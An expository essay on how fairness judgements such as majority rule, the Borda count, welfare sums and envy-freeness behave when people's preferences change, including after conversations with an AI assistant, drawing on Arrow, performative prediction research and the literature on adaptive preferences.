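# Fairness judgements built from preferences that change through conversation with an AI assistant

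## How fairness judgements depend on people's preferences

People often judge whether a collective decision is fair by checking it against what the members of the group want. They count votes, add up how much each person gains, or ask whether anyone would prefer someone else's share. Social choice theory, which studies these procedures, began with Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France and took its modern form around 1950 with the economist Kenneth Arrow. *From AI to Computational Social Choice* (Lang, 2022) lists voting, fair allocation and participatory budgeting among its branches. These procedures all need people's preferences as input, and the theory mostly takes those preferences as given. This is harder to do when people discuss a question with an AI assistant before saying what they prefer, because the conversation may change their preferences.

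A hypothetical community workshop has five members: Ana, Ben, Carla, Dov and Esther. They have $10,000 to spend this year, $2,000 for each member, and are considering three plans. The tools plan spends every share on tools, and the courses plan spends every share on courses. The split plan buys tools for Ana, Ben and Carla and courses for Dov and Esther. Members lend each other their tools, so each cares about the others' shares as well as their own. All five have discussed the plans with the same assistant, and they want to know which plan is fair.

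| Members | Ranking, best first | Rating out of 10 (tools / split / courses) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | tools, split, courses | 6 / 5 / 3 |
| Dov, Esther | split, courses, tools | 2 / 9 / 7 |

The table shows a *preference profile*, the list of everyone's preferences at one time. An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes a profile and returns a collective ranking, choice or allocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives a formula for the number of possible rules, which comes to 6,561 for just three voters and two options, with ties allowed. A *fairness verdict* is a judgement of whether an outcome is fair, reached by applying a stated test to a profile.

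### Four tests on one profile

Majority rule compares options two at a time and favours the one more people prefer. In the workshop, the tools plan beats both the split plan and the courses plan by three to two, so it wins under majority rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that works for every possible profile, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changed votes. Positive response means, among other things, that one voter's change of mind breaks a tie.

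With three options, majority votes between pairs can form a cycle. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow imagined three voters choosing among options A, B and C, such as disarmament, cold war and hot war. If the voters rank them ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A.

The Borda count gives each option points for its position in each person's ranking. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. The split plan wins with 7 points, ahead of the tools plan with 6 and the courses plan with 2, because Dov and Esther put the tools plan last.

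The welfare sum adds up how well each person does, so it needs the ratings. The tools plan totals 22, the split plan 33 and the courses plan 23, so the majority's winner comes last. If Ana, Ben and Carla had instead rated the plans 9, 4 and 2, and Dov and Esther 4, 6 and 5, everyone would still rank the plans the same way, but the tools plan would win with 35. Arrow thought that adding one person's satisfaction to another's had no meaning. Amartya Sen later worked out which comparisons between people each kind of rule needs. The sum needs a unit of gain to mean the same for everybody. If we accept that it does, majority rule looks less attractive whenever some people have more at stake than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that the total is then highest when each person's vote counts in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. In the table's ratings, the three tools supporters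 each have 1 point at stake in the choice between tools and split, and the other two each have 7.

An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. The split plan is envy-free as long as Ana, Ben and Carla prefer tools to a course, and Dov and Esther prefer a course to tools. If Ana comes to prefer a course, she envies Dov, and the plan is no longer envy-free even though the allocation hasn't changed. The other two plans give everyone the same share, so they are envy-free whatever people prefer. The tools plan, for example, is envy-free even though Dov and Esther rank it last.

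So the verdict depends on the test as well as on the profile. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give a clearer example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count picks C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff drops the option with the fewest first places, transfers its votes to those voters' next choices, and picks A. The majorities form a cycle, so ranked pairs discards the narrowest one (12 to 11 for A over B) and picks B.

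Very small changes in a profile can matter too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice, fifteen people rank four options, and the Borda count puts z ahead of x by 52 points to 51. Then one person changes their ranking from y, x, z, w to x, y, w, z, and x leads z by 52 to 51, even though that person preferred x to z both before and after. A conversation only about how x compares with y and how z compares with w could have changed the winner.

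### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could avoid all such trouble. In the form now standard, he set five conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a proper ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group's ranking.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
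- No single person's preferences always decide the matter.

With at least two people and three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority fails the condition against cycles. The Borda count fails the fourth condition, usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the fifteen-person example shows. The result does not apply to the welfare sum, which uses more information than rankings contain, or to envy-freeness, which does not rank the options.

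The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that the theorem considers many profiles because Arrow wanted a rule that a group could settle on before anyone knew its members' preferences. The rule therefore had to work for whatever preferences they turned out to have. Each profile describes one way the same people's tastes and values could have been. The profiles are alternatives rather than stages in time, so the theorem doesn't address how preferences might change from one profile to another.

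Ian Little, an early critic, discussed changing tastes in 1952. He wrote that if tastes change, we may expect a new collective ordering, but have no reason to demand that it resemble the old one in any particular way. Independence, however, does require some resemblance when applied to two dates. If each workshop member's ranking of tools against split is the same in June as in January, a rule that satisfies independence must rank those two plans the same way in both months. Independence doesn't determine whether June's or January's preferences should count when they differ.

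Sensitivity to preferences is not always a defect, though. Arrow thought the group's ranking should generally change when its members' values change. He argued that assuming otherwise means believing in an objective social good that exists independently of what individuals desire.

One way around the theorem is to stop requiring a rule to handle every profile of preferences. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles cannot occur if the options can be ordered from left to right so that each person likes an option less the further it lies in either direction from their favourite. Some political theorists think group discussion can produce these "single-peaked" preferences by getting people to see the question along the same dimension. Results from deliberative polls, in which researchers record people's preferences before and after discussion, are consistent with that idea, though the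 evidence is still thin. If the idea is right, discussion can change whether a majority verdict exists, as well as which verdict it is.

### Belief, attitude, preference and choice

A conversation could change at least four things. A *belief* is about how things are, such as Ana's belief that the old lathe will fail within a year. An *attitude* is a leaning for or against something, such as her liking for the idea of training. A *preference* compares options, as when she ranks the tools plan above the split plan. A *choice* is what a person does, such as how Ana fills in her ballot.

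Preferences often rest on beliefs. In a standard example from social choice, two men both prefer fighting a duel to not fighting it because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their agreement is a poor guide to what would be good for them, and correcting their beliefs would probably change at least one man's preference about the duel without changing what he ultimately wants. Attitudes are more loosely tied to preferences. Ana could warm to courses and still rank all three plans in the same order. Majority rule and the Borda count would then give the same results as before, although her ratings, and so the welfare sum, may have changed. Experiments on conversation with AI systems mostly measure beliefs and attitudes, so changes in the preference profile usually have to be inferred.

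Arrow also separated *tastes*, which rank outcomes by what the person directly consumes, from *values*, which add the person's general standards of equity. He admitted that the line between them is not clear-cut. The distinction still matters for the workshop because envy-freeness depends only on how each member compares shares, whereas a vote on whole plans also depends on what members think about everyone's shares. An assistant that persuaded Ben to believe more strongly in equality could change his vote without changing the result of the envy test.

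Choices are an unreliable guide to preferences. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human feedback, describes a smart pantry that records someone eating Doritos whenever they are available and infers that the person prefers them, when the person would rather eat something healthier but gives in to habit. It also cites studies in which doctors' prescribing shifts over the day as they tire. Ballots can also mislead, because the voter in the fifteen-person example gets an outcome they like better by submitting the second ranking and so has a reason to submit it even if they never changed their mind. Nobody can tell from the ballot alone whether that voter was persuaded or voted tactically.

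Designers of AI systems that learn from behaviour usually allow for some error in people's choices. The common model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more reliably. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people depart from the optimum in systematic ways that random noise does not capture. They also argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. If so, a conversation that gives Ana a new reason is one of the normal ways she forms a preference, and a fair procedure may have no earlier, untouched preference to recover. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind people's answers correspond to anything real, and whether somebody could remove inconvenient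 feedback under cover of correcting for distortions.

### Where assistants and aggregation meet

Developers already aggregate preferences when they train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward model that scores each answer, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the voting rule that the fitting step applies when raters disagree.

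The usual reward model assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer y to answer z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Suppose the developer knows the true share of raters who prefer each answer to each other one, and can give every answer any score. Define the Borda score of y as the probability that a random rater prefers y to a randomly drawn alternative z. Setting the derivative of the training loss to zero gives

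Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so ranking the answers by fitted score gives exactly the same order as ranking them by Borda score. In real training, the data are sparse and the model is restricted, so the match is only approximate. If the developer first reduces each comparison to its majority winner, training instead ranks answers by how many pairwise majority contests they win.

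An assistant trained this way behaves like the Borda count. It favours answers that most raters find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which critics of the rule regard as a bias towards blandness. Near-duplicate answers also affect the result. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a dinner vote under plurality, the rule that counts only first choices. A Chinese restaurant has 52% support and an Indian one has 48%. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed separately, its support splits into 26% and 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins. They note that the Borda count is also highly vulnerable to duplicates, and chatbots produce many answers that differ only in wording.

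These researchers argue that developers should choose the rule openly. Someone has to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. They expect that borrowing from social choice will make the system fairer, its feedback more accurate, and the public more willing to accept it. They allow that some democratic norms may not carry over. Elections normally treat all voters alike, but the researchers point out that some evaluators may be influenced by others, in which case their answers are not fully independent.

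The same questions arise when people write a model's rules. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, uses a list of written principles, called a constitution, to guide training. Its developers said they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way. A public process could choose them instead, and Halpern and colleagues treat a constitution as the result of aggregating people's views about principles. The principles can also take the place of voters, with the possible answers ranked separately under each one.

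An assistant can also take part in decisions that have nothing to do with building AI. The Stanford chapter mentions an assistant that helps a family plan a holiday and has to combine what its members want. Halpern and colleagues point to systems that mediate group deliberation and help people find shared positions. The workshop's assistant has a smaller role. It only talks to the members beforehand, and doesn't vote or draw up a plan.

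Standard theory has little to offer here, as Arrow recognised. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he assumed that individual values are "taken as data" and that the decision process cannot alter them. He added that if the method of choice can affect people's values, it becomes much harder to say what makes one method preferable to another. Preferences are *endogenous* when the process or outcome being judged can change them. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) reverses the usual picture by explaining one individual's decision as a kind of social choice over the influences acting on that person.

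Suppose Carla talks with the assistant for an evening and afterwards ranks the split plan first and the tools plan second. The majority switches from the tools plan to the split plan, three to two. Ana and Ben might complain that the assistant had decided the vote, and Carla might answer that she had just thought it over. What happens to a fairness verdict if the assistant helps form the preferences it is based on?

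## What it means for a fairness judgement to be unstable

Majority rule is still easy to apply if Carla changes her mind before the vote, whatever her friends think of how she came to change it. It is harder to apply when preferences change after the decision, and because of it. Suppose Carla still favours the tools plan on the day of the vote, the plan wins three to two, and the members buy the tools. Over the next few months she finds that she rarely borrows any, talks this over with the assistant, and comes to rank the split plan first. If the same five people voted again on the same three plans, the split plan would win. The tools plan had majority support when it was chosen but lost it after the members acted on the result.

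### The response map

Let P be the profile, F the aggregation rule and x = F(P) the outcome it selects. The *response map* R gives the profile R(P, x) that exists once people have lived with x. Other influences, such as the assistant's advice, also shape the new profile. The notation R(P, x) holds them fixed, so a different assistant may mean a different map. The verdict in favour of x is *stable* if

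F(R(P, x)) = x,

that is, if the rule still selects x from the new profile. The same check works for yes-or-no tests. If the split plan is envy-free today, that verdict is stable as long as nobody envies anyone after the members have received their shares. Arrow's assumption that the decision process leaves people's values alone amounts to R(P, x) = P, which makes every verdict stable.

The second vote has to be on the original options. Once the workshop owns plenty of tools, its members may all want next year's money to go on courses, but that is a different question. This year's verdict fails only if they come to wish they had spent this year's money differently. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, describe a similar problem in schools that use early-warning systems. Staff correctly identify a student as likely to drop out and help the student, who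 then graduates, which makes the prediction look wrong.

### Nine people and two options

Nine people choose between A and B by majority, so five votes are enough. For simplicity, suppose that A's later support depends only on which option the group chose. Here are four hypothetical groups.

| Group | A's supporters after choosing A | A's supporters after choosing B | Stable choices |
|---|---|---|---|
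| Fickle | 4 | 5 | none |
| Loyal | 6 | 3 | A and B |
| Leaning to B | 4 | 3 | B |
| Leaning to A | 6 | 5 | A |

If the group leaning to B starts with A, the next vote changes the choice to B, and later votes keep it there. The members might well regard this single reversal as correcting a mistake.

If the fickle group chooses A, only four of its nine members then support A, so B wins the next vote. If it chooses B, five then support A, so A wins the next vote. If the group votes every year, it will alternate between A and B forever, and every year five members will live under an option they would vote against. Unlike the majority cycle in Arrow's example, where a single profile has no winner, this cycle occurs over time, and each profile has a clear winner.

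In the loyal group, the first vote determines which option most people end up supporting. If five people favour A at the first vote, A wins and its support grows to six. If one of those five had voted for B instead, B would have won and its support would have grown to six. Either way, a visitor arriving a year later would find that most of the group was content with its choice, but could not tell from this that the other choice would have been just as popular.

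Whether a fairness judgement is stable depends on whether each choice leaves its own supporters above or below half of the group, not on how much preferences change. The fickle group's judgement is unstable even though A's support differs by only one person between its two possible futures, compared with three for the loyal group.

A verdict can also pass the stability test only because acting on it changed the people who judge it. Suppose that five of the nine favour A in January. If the group waited a year to decide, two of the five would learn more about A and turn against it, and B would win. Instead the group chooses A at once and gets used to it, and by December six support it. The rule returns A both times, so the verdict is stable, but only because of A's effect on the group. Polls before and after the decision cannot reveal this, because they don't show what people would have preferred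 if the group had not chosen A. The best-known case is adaptation to a poor share, but people can also come to like something because they have found out that it is good. The response map may be identical in both cases, so it doesn't settle which profile should count.

### Election forecasts that come true

Social scientists met a similar problem in forecasting. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes what people do and so becomes inaccurate. If the forecaster allows for their reaction, they react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end. Herbert Simon, writing about elections in 1954, answered that a published forecast can still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, gave the same answer for prices.

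Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain Simon's argument with a square and a pencil. The bottom edge shows the share of the vote that the forecaster announces for a candidate, from 0 to 1, and the side shows the share that the candidate then gets. Forecast and result agree on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The voters' reaction to a forecast of 0 is a point on the left edge, and their reaction to a forecast of 1 is a point on the right edge. Any line that joins these two points inside the square without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal. So if the result varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast comes true.

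The argument holds whether voters move towards the leading party (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect), and some do each. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, so people's sense of fairness can be part of their response.

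*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains a formula that suits a candidate whose supporters stay at home when the race looks settled. If the candidate would win with probability p in the absence of a forecast, publishing a forecast of q changes the probability to

w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × p, where w = 4(q − 0.5)².

When p = 0.8, a forecast of 80% lowers the candidate's chance to about 69%, which makes the forecast wrong. A forecast of 69% would also be wrong, because the chance would then be about 76%. A forecast of 73.4% would be correct, because it would leave the chance at 73.4%.

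Simon's argument shows that such a forecast exists, but not how to find it. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied that the philosopher Roger Buck had misunderstood the theorem by taking it to mean that a forecaster who keeps making corrections will eventually catch up with the public. Suppose that a forecast of q always produced a result of 1 − q. A forecast of one half would come true, but a forecaster who started at 0.6 would correct it to 0.4, then back to 0.6, and never reach one half. To publish the right number at the first attempt, forecasters must know how the public will react, including how far people will believe them. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that they may never know this. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, argued that in markets with uncertainty a statistically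 correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

### Why a majority decision escapes the argument

A forecaster can announce any number between 0 and 1, but the nine voters can only choose A or B. In a redrawn square, A's support at one vote runs along the bottom and its support at the next vote runs up the side. For the fickle group, the line is flat at 5/9 until A's support reaches one half, then drops to 4/9 and stays there. The left part lies above the diagonal and the right part below it, so the line jumps across the diagonal without touching it. Simon's argument no longer applies, because it needs an unbroken line. For the loyal group, the flat parts lie at 3/9 and 6/9, and each crosses the diagonal, which gives the two stable choices.

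The jump comes from majority rule. Every member's liking for A might change slightly and smoothly, but when support is near one half, a slight change can produce a completely different outcome. Cutoffs cause jumps in other settings too. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold receive extra help. Students just below the threshold are much more likely to graduate than students just above it.

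Some critics think the problem invalidates Simon's theorem entirely. John Barrow of the University of Sussex objected that the fixed-point theorem behind it "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". This seems too strong for large elections. If the only break in continuity comes from rounding to whole voters, some forecast will be wrong by at most half a voter, which is negligible among a million. Barrow is right about nine people choosing between two options. *Fixed points and free will*, a forum post, makes the same point about one person. If someone announces which of two actions you will take, you can always take the other.

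Palacio-Vera's model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. The model has a stable equilibrium when a sizeable proportion of people are hermits. The fickle group resembles the hermits but cycles endlessly, probably because the nine people must all live with A or all live with B, whereas drivers can split between two roads in any proportion.

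Farina and Perdomo prove that developers of prediction models can get around jumps by choosing at random among several models, however people respond. Tossing a coin would not make the fickle group's judgement stable, though. If the nine voters toss a coin every year, A and B will each have 4.5 supporters on average, but whichever option the coin picks, five of the nine will then prefer the other.

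Dividing the money works better, where that is possible. Suppose there are 900 people in the same proportions, and A's support falls steadily from 500 when A gets none of the budget to 400 when it gets all of it. The group would have to give up majority rule and fund A in proportion to its support. Giving A half the budget then leaves it with 450 supporters, half the group, so the division is stable.

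### Stable does not mean good

Machine-learning researchers study the same circularity in models that influence the data developers later use to retrain them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. They call such predictions *performative*. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) mentions that these loops occur in recommender systems, allocation problems and language modelling.

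A model is *performatively stable* if no other available model would have done better on the data that resulted from using the first, so retraining on that data gives the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it does best when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. In the workshop, acting on an outcome is like using a model, and voting again is like retraining. The theorems concern prediction error and similar losses, so they apply to fairness verdicts only by analogy.

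Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how a stable forecast differs from an optimal one. In a simplified version, the forecaster announces a probability of heads of 0.5 + θ, and the true probability then becomes 0.5 + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast is 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that such a gap is typical. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast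 almost surely differs from the probability it produces.

If the coin's forecaster starts at θ = 0 and repeatedly updates to match the latest results, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable value of 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way whenever εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. A jump like the one in majority rule breaks the condition, because an arbitrarily small change in support can have a large effect.

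Repeated retraining can converge to a bad model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a problem whose only stable model is the worst one available. In one version, a model is a number θ between −10 and 10, using it moves the data to z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. On any fixed data the best choice is θ = z, so a developer who starts at θ = 4 retrains to 3, then to 2.25, and approaches 0. Each step lowers the loss on the latest data but raises it once the data have responded to the new model. The loss after that response is −0.25θ², which rises from −4 to −2.25 to about −1.27 and approaches 0, the highest value it can take.

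Being right on average is no protection either. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, imagines an event whose probability is p + 0.01 after a forecast p of one half or less, and p − 0.01 after any higher forecast. No single forecast matches the probability it produces. A forecaster who picks at random between one half and a number just above it will be right on average, with almost no sign of error in the results. But the event is then close to a coin toss, and the squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this problem. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have been wrong only 1% of the time.

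Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data that people see there never challenge the model. They also distinguish two ways a company can come to predict its users well. It can *learn* what they are like, or it can *steer* them towards behaviour that fits its predictions. A fairness verdict can gain support in the same two ways. Suppose that four of the loyal group's nine members favour A and a manager imposes it anyway. A year later six favour it, and a majority vote confirms the manager's choice. Steering produced the net gain of two supporters that gave A its majority. Even if B would have suited all nine better, votes held under A might never show it.

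### The margin

Most changes of preference make no difference to a verdict. The *margin* is the smallest change in the profile that would reverse the verdict. With nine voters, it takes one person changing sides to reverse a 5–4 result, two to reverse a 6–3 result, and five to reverse a unanimous one. If fewer people change sides than the margin, the verdict is stable however else their preferences change. The margin is useful because hardly anyone will know the whole response map. If a group of nine can be confident that no more than one member will change sides, only a 5–4 result is at risk.

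The number of people who change their minds is, by itself, a poor guide to whether a collective verdict will change. Suppose that 100 people favour A over B by 60 to 40, and then 15 of A's supporters and 15 of B's switch sides. Thirty people have switched, but the result is still 60 to 40. If the group had started at 51 to 49, two people moving from A to B would have reversed the result. So an experiment that finds that a conversation changed 10% of participants' choices doesn't tell us whether it would change a collective verdict unless we also know which way they moved and how close the vote was.

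Margins can also shrink gradually. If A starts with 60 supporters out of 100 and loses four a year, it still wins with 56 after one year and 52 after two, but loses with 48 after three. The stability test covers only one step, so a verdict that passes it once may fail later. A verdict is guaranteed to last only if the profile stops changing or the yearly losses add up to less than the margin.

The margin also depends on the test. Carla's move to the split plan reverses the majority verdict but increases the split plan's Borda lead over the tools plan from 7–6 to 8–5. If Dov and Esther instead come to prefer the tools plan to the courses plan, while still ranking the split plan first, the majority verdict doesn't change, but the tools plan wins the Borda count 8–7. Neither change necessarily threatens the split plan's 10-point lead in the welfare sum. The verdict that the split plan is envy-free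 may have the smallest margin of all. If Ana only slightly prefers tools to a course, a slight change in her view is enough to overturn that verdict, however firmly the other four hold their views.

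## Preferences that respond to what a person receives

The workshop's split plan is envy-free on the day the members choose it, but living with it may change what they want. After watching Dov for a few months, Ana may decide that his course looks more fun than her new drill. People who missed out on something they wanted may also stop minding, so their envy disappears even though they have received nothing more.

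### Counting envy

Envy-freeness, which the economist Duncan Foley introduced in 1967, is a yes-or-no test, but researchers can also count how much envy an allocation causes. Ramírez Barrios, Díaz Ochoa and Schneider (2006), in *How fair is an equitable distribution?*, did this in a computer simulation with 100 people and 100 kinds of goods. It works like this:

1. Each person has a list that ranks all 100 kinds, with no ties.
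2. A depot holds a limited number of units of each kind.
3. People queue in random order and enter the depot one at a time. Each fills a basket with the same number of units, M. They take as many as they can of the kind at the top of their list, then go on to the second kind if the first runs out, and so on.
4. Once everyone has a basket, the computer picks pairs of people at random and lets the two look into each other's baskets. Each person makes f such comparisons on average.

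To compare baskets, each person first checks the kind at the top of their own list. If the other basket holds more of it, they are envious, and if it holds less, they are satisfied. If the numbers are equal, they check the second kind, and so on down the list. Total envy, E, is the number of times one person envies another, and a separate figure counts the people who envy at least one other person. Someone who envies three neighbours adds three to the first figure and one to the second. People cannot swap, so they can do nothing about their envy.

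Under these rules, nobody envies anyone behind them in the queue. Each person who enters the depot takes either a full basket of what they most want or all that is left of it, so they leave nothing they would rather have had. People envy only those who entered earlier and had similar tastes.

Ramírez Barrios and colleagues varied how evenly the depot stocked the different kinds and found that more even supplies did not remove envy. If anything, the number of envious people rose slightly, probably because even supplies do not match uneven demand. If 100 people each pick a favourite at random from 100 kinds, about 37 kinds will be nobody's favourite and about 26 will be the favourite of two or more people. If the depot then holds exactly M units of each kind, at most about 63 people can fill their baskets with their favourite.

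Stocking more of each good worked better at reducing envy. About 15% of people were envious when the depot held roughly 100 units of each kind, and about 7% when it held roughly 300. Envy rose with the logarithm of the basket size, M, because larger baskets let the people at the front take more of the popular goods.

The count is also rather sensitive, because one extra unit of a favourite good outweighs everything else in the basket. Someone with two units of their favourite and eight of their second choice is counted as envying a neighbour with three units of that favourite and seven of something they can't stand, even though many people in that position would not want to trade.

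### When envious people change their minds

In the first simulation the lists never change. The paper describing it calls this unrealistic and mentions that a magazine about fashion and celebrities can change what people want. *Fairness State with Plastic Preferences* (2006), by two of the same authors, Ramirez Barrios and Diaz Ochoa, keeps the depot, the queue and the baskets but adds a rule. A person who sees in a neighbour's basket a good that they wanted and failed to get throws away their list and draws a new one at random. The paper also considers people who learn from earlier rounds, but simulates only the random version, to see how an "impulsive" person would affect the pattern of envy.

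With rigid lists, total envy grew in proportion to f, the number of comparisons, whereas the earlier paper had fitted a quadratic curve. We would expect proportional growth when neither lists nor baskets change, since every new comparison has the same chance of revealing envy. With plastic lists, envy grew as f^p, where p is below 1, but the paper does not give its exact value. If p were one half, four times as many comparisons would double the envy, whereas with rigid lists they would quadruple it.

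A hypothetical case with two people shows how this can happen. A workshop has one place on a welding course and one on a pottery course, and both Dov and Esther want welding. Esther is ahead in the queue and takes it. Dov gets pottery and envies her. He then draws a new ranking of the two courses at random, which has a one in two chance of putting pottery first. If it does, he no longer envies Esther and the allocation passes the test, although both still have the same places.

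If Dov draws the old list again, he will still envy Esther at the next comparison and redraw. On average he will feel envy only about twice (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), however many times he looks, whereas with a fixed list he would feel it every time. The new lists are random, but Dov throws away each one that makes him envious and keeps the first one that suits what he has.

With more people, a single redraw can make things worse. Suppose Carla has a place on a carpentry course, and Dov at first ranks welding above pottery and pottery above carpentry, so he envies only Esther. One time in three, his new list will put pottery last, and he will envy Carla as well. On average he will envy one person after the redraw, as before. If there were 100 people on 100 different courses, a random list would leave him envying about half of the other 99, and he would need many redraws to find a list that suited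 him.

In the simulation, neighbours trigger a change in a person's preferences but have no influence on the new list, which is random. Real people rarely change their minds at random. The plastic version also needed so much computing that Ramirez Barrios and Diaz Ochoa ran it only for small and moderate numbers of comparisons, so their exponent for how quickly envy builds up may not hold for longer runs.

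The simulation shows that envy grows more slowly when preferences can change, not that fairness verdicts become unstable. Under its rules, people revise their preference lists only when they are envious, so an allocation that starts envy-free stays envy-free. However, an allocation that failed the test can later pass it because the people who lost out have stopped wanting what they missed. Ramirez Barrios and Diaz Ochoa regard this effect as positive, but admit that in the worst case it can look like "resignation".

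### Sour grapes

Philosophers had been arguing about resignation of this kind for more than twenty years. In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees some ripe grapes, cannot reach them, and announces that they are too green. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the story to argue against utilitarianism, the view that a good choice gives people as much as possible of what they want. A utilitarian would say that the fox loses no welfare if he is denied the grapes, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced that he can't have them, so it is hard to justify keeping them from him by pointing to what he wants. Elster used the term *adaptive preferences* for preferences that people have adjusted in this way to what they can get.

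Elster had already made the argument against every variety of utilitarianism, including those that use only rankings, in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982). It seems to apply just as well to majority rule, the Borda count and the envy test. The fox's response map resembles that of the loyal group of nine voters. If he gets the grapes he will presumably go on wanting them, and if he doesn't he will stop, so either allocation would pass a stability test.

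Elster's definition concerns only how a preference comes about. The preference changes, without the person noticing, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* contrasts this with the economist Amartya Sen's version, which is concerned with how well people's lives actually go. Sen wrote in 1985 that a sense of what is feasible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". Because somebody in a dire situation may have learnt to be pleased with little, Sen concluded that happiness and satisfied desire are poor measures of wellbeing. A welfare sum based on how satisfied people feel might rate such a person as well off and give priority to somebody richer who complains more.

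Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, went further and argued that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She instead proposes a list of central capabilities, things every person should be able to do or be, whether or not people currently want everyone to have them. She notes that many people throughout history have preferred not to grant women many of these capabilities.

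One of Nussbaum's examples is Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. It does not seem to have occurred to her that it violated her rights. She eventually left, and later spent much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police. If asked during the marriage whether she was being treated unjustly, she might well have said no. She had disliked the abuse all along, so her belief about what she was entitled to seems to be mainly what changed.

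Nussbaum also describes women who became much more discontented after a consciousness-raising programme, although their water supply had not got worse. They then asked their local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Anyone who judged the programme only by polling the women's satisfaction would have concluded that it had failed.

The three accounts differ on Dov's case. If he comes to like pottery because he is unconsciously protecting himself from disappointment, his preference is adaptive in Elster's sense. Sen and Nussbaum would have little reason to worry about it, because missing a welding course does not leave a person badly off. A woman who has thought carefully about her poverty and decided to make the best of it may not fit Elster's description, but Sen would still object to measuring her wellbeing by how content she is.

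### When adaptation is reasonable

Some critics doubt that the people in Nussbaum's examples had adaptive preferences. They argue that the women who put up with dirty water always preferred clean water but did not know they could get it, so they needed information rather than different desires. The critics add that when deprived people have acquired a taste for something outsiders think bad, they are usually still better off getting it. The first argument fits Vasanti, who never wanted the abuse. It is less helpful to someone designing a vote or survey, because people who think an option is impossible may not mention it, even if they would prefer it.

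Others accept that people adapt but deny that this is always a fault. An injured runner who takes up swimming and comes to love it has adapted to what is available, and few people would call that irrational. Elster approved of what he called *character planning*, in which people recognise their limits and deliberately shape their desires to fit. It is hard to say how this differs from sour grapes.

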